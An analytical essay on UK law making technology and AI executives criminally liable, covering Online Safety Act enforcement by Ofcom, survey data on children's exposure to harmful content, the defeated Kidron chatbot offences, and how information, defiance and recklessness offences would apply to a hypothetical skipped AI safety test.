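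A company names its responsible senior manager in its answer to Ofcom, so one that never answers has no named manager to prosecute. Its officers could still be liable under the general rule in section 202, if prosecutors could identify them and bring them to trial. The extradition treaty between Britain and the United States covers only conduct punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. Ignoring Ofcom is not a crime in America, so an executive there who never visits Britain is unlikely to face trial.

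Unlike an unpaid fine, a criminal charge can make it risky for an executive to travel to the UK. That might matter to someone with family or business there, but it is probably a minor inconvenience for the people who run a small foreign site. The threat is much more serious for managers who live in Britain. Most of them work for British companies or the UK offices of large foreign ones, while Ofcom's early fines have mostly gone to other kinds of provider.

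### Whether children see less harmful content

On 22 October 2026 Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children*, its first statutory review of the subject. According to Reed Smith's summary, most children reported seeing harmful content in a four-week period, and Ofcom found no significant change in the nine months after the duties began in July 2025. Ofcom called this "concerning".

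Its May report includes a before-and-after comparison for the first four months, based on a regular survey. Researchers gave children aged 11 to 17 a list of types of harmful content, without showing them any examples, and asked which they had seen in the previous four weeks.

| Share of 11–17s who recalled seeing | March–April 2025 | November–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content on the list | 70% | 73% |
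| The most harmful types, which services must keep from all children | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Something inappropriate that upset, scared or discomforted them | 29% | 24% |

Ofcom treated the first two results as unchanged and the rise in bullying content as significant. It thought the fall in the last row might mean that children were seeing less of the worst material. Among children who had seen the most harmful types, the share who had seen them on TikTok rose from 35% to 42%, while the shares for YouTube and Facebook each fell by seven percentage points.

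The main measure records whether children saw harmful content, but not how much they saw. It counts a child as exposed in both surveys even if they went from seeing fifty self-harm videos a month to seeing two. The answers also depend on memory, and news coverage of the new rules could have made children more likely to notice harmful content and report it. The finding should be treated with caution, but it still isn't good news, because if the duties had sharply reduced the number of children who see such content at all, the survey should have picked up some of the change.

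Witnesses offered other explanations in *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the Communications and Digital Committee's transcript of evidence to the House of Lords on 3 November. Jeremy Wright said that online harms keep multiplying, so a lack of improvement might not mean that the Act was failing. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped devise the Act's approach, said that enforcement had only just begun. Wright also thought the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. If he is right, Ofcom's reluctance directly affects managers, because nobody can commit the section 138 offence unless Ofcom has issued an order.

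None of this can isolate the effect of the threat of prison. Section 138 had been in force since January 2024, but Ofcom could not issue orders about the child safety duties until those duties began in July 2025. Platforms then faced new codes, fines, possible blocking and possible prison for their managers all at once, so if exposure had halved, nobody could have said which was responsible. Exposure did not fall, but it might have risen without these measures.

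A better test would compare similar services, some with a jail threat and some without. Search engines are the closest comparison, since they face fines but no section 138 offence over their child safety duties. But children use them very differently from social media, and Ofcom's exposure figures cover only services that carry users' posts.

### Why the lack of prosecutions proves little

No manager appears to have been charged with the Act's child safety or information offences. Griffiths's letter mentions no criminal case, and neither do Reed Smith's entries from late August to late October 2026. Ofcom would not normally bring a prosecution itself, so its silence is not conclusive, but the first charge against a technology executive would have been widely reported.

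Supporters can say that the lack of prosecutions is a sign of success. Leadsom and Margaret Hodge both said they wanted to change behaviour, not fill prisons. If the threat works, executives make sure their companies obey Ofcom's orders, and there is nobody to prosecute. But there would also be no prosecutions if executives never thought about section 138, because they obeyed for fear of fines, lived beyond the reach of British courts, or worked for companies that had never received an order. Timing could also explain the lack of cases, because Ofcom has to complete its whole procedure first and the duties were less than a year and a half old in December 2026.

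Compliance with Ofcom's orders would be a better test of personal liability than the number of trials. If companies with managers in Britain nearly always met their deadlines, and foreign companies facing similar fines often did not, that would be weak evidence that personal liability mattered, because companies with staff in Britain usually have assets there too and so have more to lose from a fine. Board papers showing that directors approved a safety measure after lawyers warned them about section 138 would be stronger evidence. If a large company with British managers openly defied an order and prosecutors did nothing, executives elsewhere would have good reason to ignore the threat of prosecution.

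## What carries over to AI executives

In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make supplying an unsafe AI chatbot a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench (independent) peer who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed the offences. They stayed in the Crime and Policing Bill for about four weeks before the government removed them. They are the closest test so far of whether Parliament would make AI executives criminally liable. The offences resembled New Clause 2 more than section 138, because a company could have committed them without first defying Ofcom.

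### What the chatbot offences covered

Kidron's scheme consisted of six amendments, 360 and 368 to 372, set out in full in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*. Amendment 360, on terrorism and public safety, made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that promoted terrorism or real-world violence, suggested tactics or targets, threatened national security or encouraged activity that threatened public safety. Supplying a chatbot that nobody had assessed for these risks was a separate offence, as was releasing one without acting on a risk the provider had found.

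Amendment 368 applied similar rules to all kinds of illegal content. For users under 18, it also covered content harmful to children, designs that coercively prolong a conversation, and chatbots likely to mislead a child into thinking they were human. It required developers to include red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) in their risk assessments and to consider their choice of underlying model and training data.

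Under Amendment 370, if a company committed one of these offences, any director, manager, secretary or similar officer who had consented to it or connived at it was guilty too. Kidron's test for officers was narrower than the one in section 202 of the Online Safety Act because it left out neglect, but the maximum sentence was three years longer.

The text did not require proof that anyone had intended or foreseen the harmful output. Amendment 371 gave defendants a defence only if they could prove that they had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a way to report harmful content. The remaining amendments let Ofcom ask a court to restrict some chatbots and users seek a court order against a provider whose chatbot put them at risk of serious harm.

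The drafting needed more work. One line required developers of companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship, to ensure that the chatbot's language suggested users should have no other relationships. Kidron obviously meant the opposite. She had offered to work with both sides of the House to improve the text, but such a mistake is serious in an offence that carries five years in prison.

### From victory to defeat in four weeks

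| Date (2026) | Question before the Lords | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Kidron's duty to assess whether AI could create child abuse images | 121 | 145 |
| 18 March | Kidron's chatbot offences | 203 | 148 |
| 18 March | Ministers' power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services | 83 | 64 |
| 16 April | Whether to insist on the chatbot offences | 115 | 121 |

The first proposal was narrower than the later offences. It would have required a regulated provider to tell Ofcom about any risk it found within two working days, according to UK Parliament's text. Peers voted it down, as UK Parliament's division list records, and Kidron returned two weeks later with the broader scheme.

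She won easily that time. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) lists 79 Conservatives, 46 Liberal Democrats and 45 crossbenchers among her supporters, while 142 of the 148 votes against came from Labour. One of those Labour votes came from Baroness Hodge, who had argued for New Clause 2 in 2023 as the MP Margaret Hodge but was now voting with her party's government.

On 14 April the Commons rejected all six amendments. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) shows no separate division on them. MPs replaced them with a duty on ministers to report by the end of the year on their progress in regulating AI services. Two days later Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her offences and lost by six votes.

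Her support had fallen by 88 votes since March, and the government's by only 27. In UK Parliament's record of the second vote, 46 Conservatives and one bishop backed her, down from 79 Conservatives and nine bishops in March. The defeat was therefore probably due more to lower attendance than to peers changing their minds. Some may have stayed away because the Lords usually gives way once the elected House has decided.

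### The case for and against the offences

Kidron thought Ofcom's enforcement was too weak to rely on. In the March debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, she said that the Online Safety Act had led to one fine of £55,000. Ofcom had imposed several fines by then, so she was probably counting only what companies had paid. By October, only First Time Videos and one other provider had paid Ofcom, and the other provider had paid £55,000.

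She also argued that families had nowhere to go for help, because Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints and the police do not treat a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue. She told peers about Sewell Setzer, an American boy who killed himself after a chatbot had drawn him in, and whose parents had visited Parliament that month. She cited research by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan a shooting. By her count, 45 expert organisations supported her amendments.

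According to Parallel Parliament's record, Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives, shared her aim but asked who would go to prison: the engineer who built the chatbot, the employee who published it, the senior managers, the investors or the chief executive. He also asked whether Apple would be liable for listing the chatbot in its App Store.

The amendments answered only part of this. A chief executive or senior manager was liable for the company's offence only if they had consented or connived. But the main offences applied to any person or company that created, supplied or made available a chatbot. Read literally, they covered the engineer and probably the App Store, although either could have tried to prove the reasonable-steps defence. An investor who only provided money was probably not liable. Section 138 avoids most of this difficulty because the main offender is whoever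 received Ofcom's order.

Ministers preferred to put chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, told the Commons that regulation was "more effective and proportionate" than criminal law, according to Parallel Parliament. She added that Kidron's scheme would miss image generators and AI toys. In the April Lords debate, transcribed by Westminster Brief, her colleague Lord Hanson argued that the offences would leave developers unsure how to comply, catch people acting in good faith and fail to reach services overseas.

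The drafting makes the point about uncertainty a strong one. The point about overseas services is strongest for the chatbots that most worried Kidron. Amendment 369 would have let Ofcom seek a court order blocking a chatbot, but only if its provider already ran a regulated service. For a foreign chatbot outside the Online Safety Act, Kidron's scheme relied on UK courts being able to act against the provider.

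The government accepted direct criminal liability in some cases. Besides the offence on tools for faking intimate images, the same Act contains one on making or supplying tools that generate child sexual abuse images, according to Osborne Clarke's briefing. The most likely reason for the different treatment is that such tools have a criminal purpose, whereas a general chatbot has many lawful uses and its developer cannot foresee every answer.

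The Conservative MP Caroline Dinenage thought the government's approach came too late in a product's life. She compared chatbots with aircraft, whose makers do not wait for a crash to think about safety. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, complained that the government's alternative "abandons the principle of senior management liability". Whether it does depends on how ministers use their new power.

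### Whether the government's power would reach executives

The *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) says ministers wanted the power because their work with Ofcom had shown that the Online Safety Act covered chatbots unevenly. According to Osborne Clarke, a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it does not generate pornography. A chatbot that does not meet all three conditions is already covered, so its provider's officers already come under section 202.

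Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section lets ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit "priority offences", a list of serious crimes that includes terrorism. Ministers cannot change the Act's definition of harm, and both Houses must approve the regulations. Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, called these powers "extremely wide" in *Online Safety Act 2.0* (2026). Lord Davies warned that a future government could use them to remove regulation from AI altogether.

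As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have used the power. They must publish the progress report by 31 December unless they put draft regulations before Parliament first. Hanson promised to show any draft to Kidron, opposition spokespeople and the relevant select committees in advance.

Section 216A of the *Online Safety Act 2023* does not mention executives, but regulations made under it could easily extend the Act's criminal liability rules to AI executives. Section 202 applies to officers of any company that provides a "regulated service", and section 216A allows ministers to add AI services to that definition. If they did, section 202 would cover AI companies' officers without further changes. Ofcom could also send AI companies information notices, and the named senior manager would risk prosecution under section 110. If ministers instead wrote separate duties for AI companies,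 they would have to extend these rules expressly.

Even the first route would leave large gaps. Section 138 makes it a crime to defy only certain Ofcom orders. The duties that section 216A would most obviously extend to AI companies concern illegal content, and of the orders Ofcom could make about those duties, only the ones on child sexual abuse and intimate images carry a risk of prison. Ofcom could order a developer to assess whether its chatbot might help terrorists, but an executive who ignored the order would not commit an offence under section 138. The power's stated purposes do not cover lawful content that harms children, although much of Kidron's concern was about manipulative chatbots whose output is legal.

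Ministers can amend "any provision" of the Act, so they might try to close the first gap by adding terrorism to section 138. But the long list of examples in section 216A does not include new crimes, and courts tend to read such powers narrowly. Clement-Jones was therefore too pessimistic about senior managers' liability in general, but probably right about the harms he and Kidron described.

### A skipped safety test under three kinds of law

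Chatbots that groom children do harm over weeks or months, but an AI system could also contribute to a single catastrophe. A hypothetical case shows how differently a prosecutor might view the same decision.

Suppose a developer has a new model that might be able to help someone make a nerve agent. The safety lead warns the chief executive in writing that nobody has tested for this. The test would take two months, so the chief executive cancels it to keep to the launch date. The company releases the model in June, and in August a user follows the model's instructions and kills several people. No regulator has contacted the company.

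Parliament could make the chief executive liable in at least three ways:

- **Information:** the company gives a regulator false information or fails to supply what the law requires, as in section 110.
- **Defiance:** the company disobeys a regulator's order, as in section 138.
- **Recklessness:** the executive develops or releases a system while knowingly taking an unreasonable risk of severe harm.

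The first two designs extend existing British law to a new industry. Recklessness comes from the general criminal law, and none of Kidron's amendments used it. The answers below are inferences about how each design would probably work.

| Facts | Information | Defiance | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | No | No | Probably guilty |
| The chief executive also tells a regulator that the test took place | Guilty | No | Probably guilty |
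| A regulator orders the test before release and the chief executive ignores it | No | Guilty | Probably guilty |
| Nobody warns the chief executive, who never asks about testing | No | No | Probably not guilty |

**Information offences** need a regulator that can demand answers and a clear rule about what the company must disclose. They are relatively easy to prove, because investigators can compare the company's answers with its own files. But a chief executive who admits that no test was done has committed no such offence.

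Parliament could fix this by requiring developers to file a hazard assessment before every release. Failing to file one would then be an offence in itself, and the chief executive would be liable on the original facts. California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models already imposes a version of this duty by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, although the penalty is a civil fine on the company.

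Someone would still have to check whether an assessment was any good, since a company can honestly file a useless one. RPC notes that the Online Safety Act backs both Ofcom's information notices and its audit notices with criminal offences. Britain may soon have similar powers over AI developers. In October, Elle Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

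For the offence of **defiance**, the law has to define a duty to assess hazards, and a regulator has to complete its procedure before anyone can commit it. The procedure took almost seven months in the earlier example of the video platform, whereas the nerve agent attack came two months after the model's release. An order to test the model in September might prevent a second attack, but nobody could prosecute the chief executive for the first.

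The design is better suited to harms that recur. If a companion chatbot encourages self-harm, a regulator can investigate the early cases and order changes before there are many more. The design could also work for sudden harms if the order came before the release. For example, Parliament could forbid companies to release models above a certain capability until a regulator had approved their assessments, so that releasing a model without approval would itself defy the regulator. This would be a licensing system, and the regulator would need enough expertise to judge the assessments. It would also not cover harm from an unreleased model, for instance if someone stole it.

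Only a **recklessness** offence covers the chief executive on the original facts, because it does not depend on a regulator having acted. Under the Law Lords' test in *R v G* (2003), a defendant must have known about the risk, and taking it must have been unreasonable in the circumstances they knew of. The safety lead's warning would be strong evidence that the chief executive knew about the risk.

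Without that warning the case would be much weaker, so the law could reward executives for not asking. English courts have already dealt with a similar problem in gross negligence manslaughter, which does not even require the defendant to have noticed the risk. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly, and he later died of a condition the examination would have revealed. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had done her job. A developer that skips a test could make the same argument about what the test would have found.

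Kidron's offence of supplying an unassessed chatbot avoids this problem, since the missing assessment is enough. It would probably have made the company guilty in June, before anyone died, and the chief executive guilty of consenting to the offence. It would not have applied to a specialised chemistry model that did not imitate human conversation.

Proving that the risk was unreasonable could also be difficult. A jury would have to weigh the danger against the model's benefits, and the defence would point to any rival that had released a similar model without the test. A legal duty to carry out particular tests would make the question much easier to decide, so recklessness works better alongside a defined duty than as a substitute for one.

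If the offence required actual deaths, prosecutors would also have to prove that the developer caused them. English law usually treats a person's free and informed decision as breaking the chain of causation, as the Law Lords held in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), where a man had supplied heroin that another man injected. The poisoner's decision to attack could protect the developer in the same way. Parliament could avoid this problem by making it an offence to create the risk, whether or not anyone is hurt, as health and safety law already does for employers. The criminal offence for senior bankers instead requires the harm to have happened.

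### Civil liability as a milder alternative

In September 2026 the Lords debated making executives liable in civil law for their companies' cybersecurity. The same could be done for AI safety. A civil case needs proof only on the balance of probabilities, and the executive risks losing money or being banned from the industry, but not going to prison. If the test were whether the executive had taken reasonable steps, as it is for senior bankers, a chief executive who never asked about testing could also be liable.

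The lower stakes would make it easier for Parliament to use a broad standard, and the regulator could act over a careless decision that had not yet hurt anyone. But the threat would also be weaker, because a company that expected to earn billions from an early launch could promise to reimburse its executive, unless the law prohibited it.
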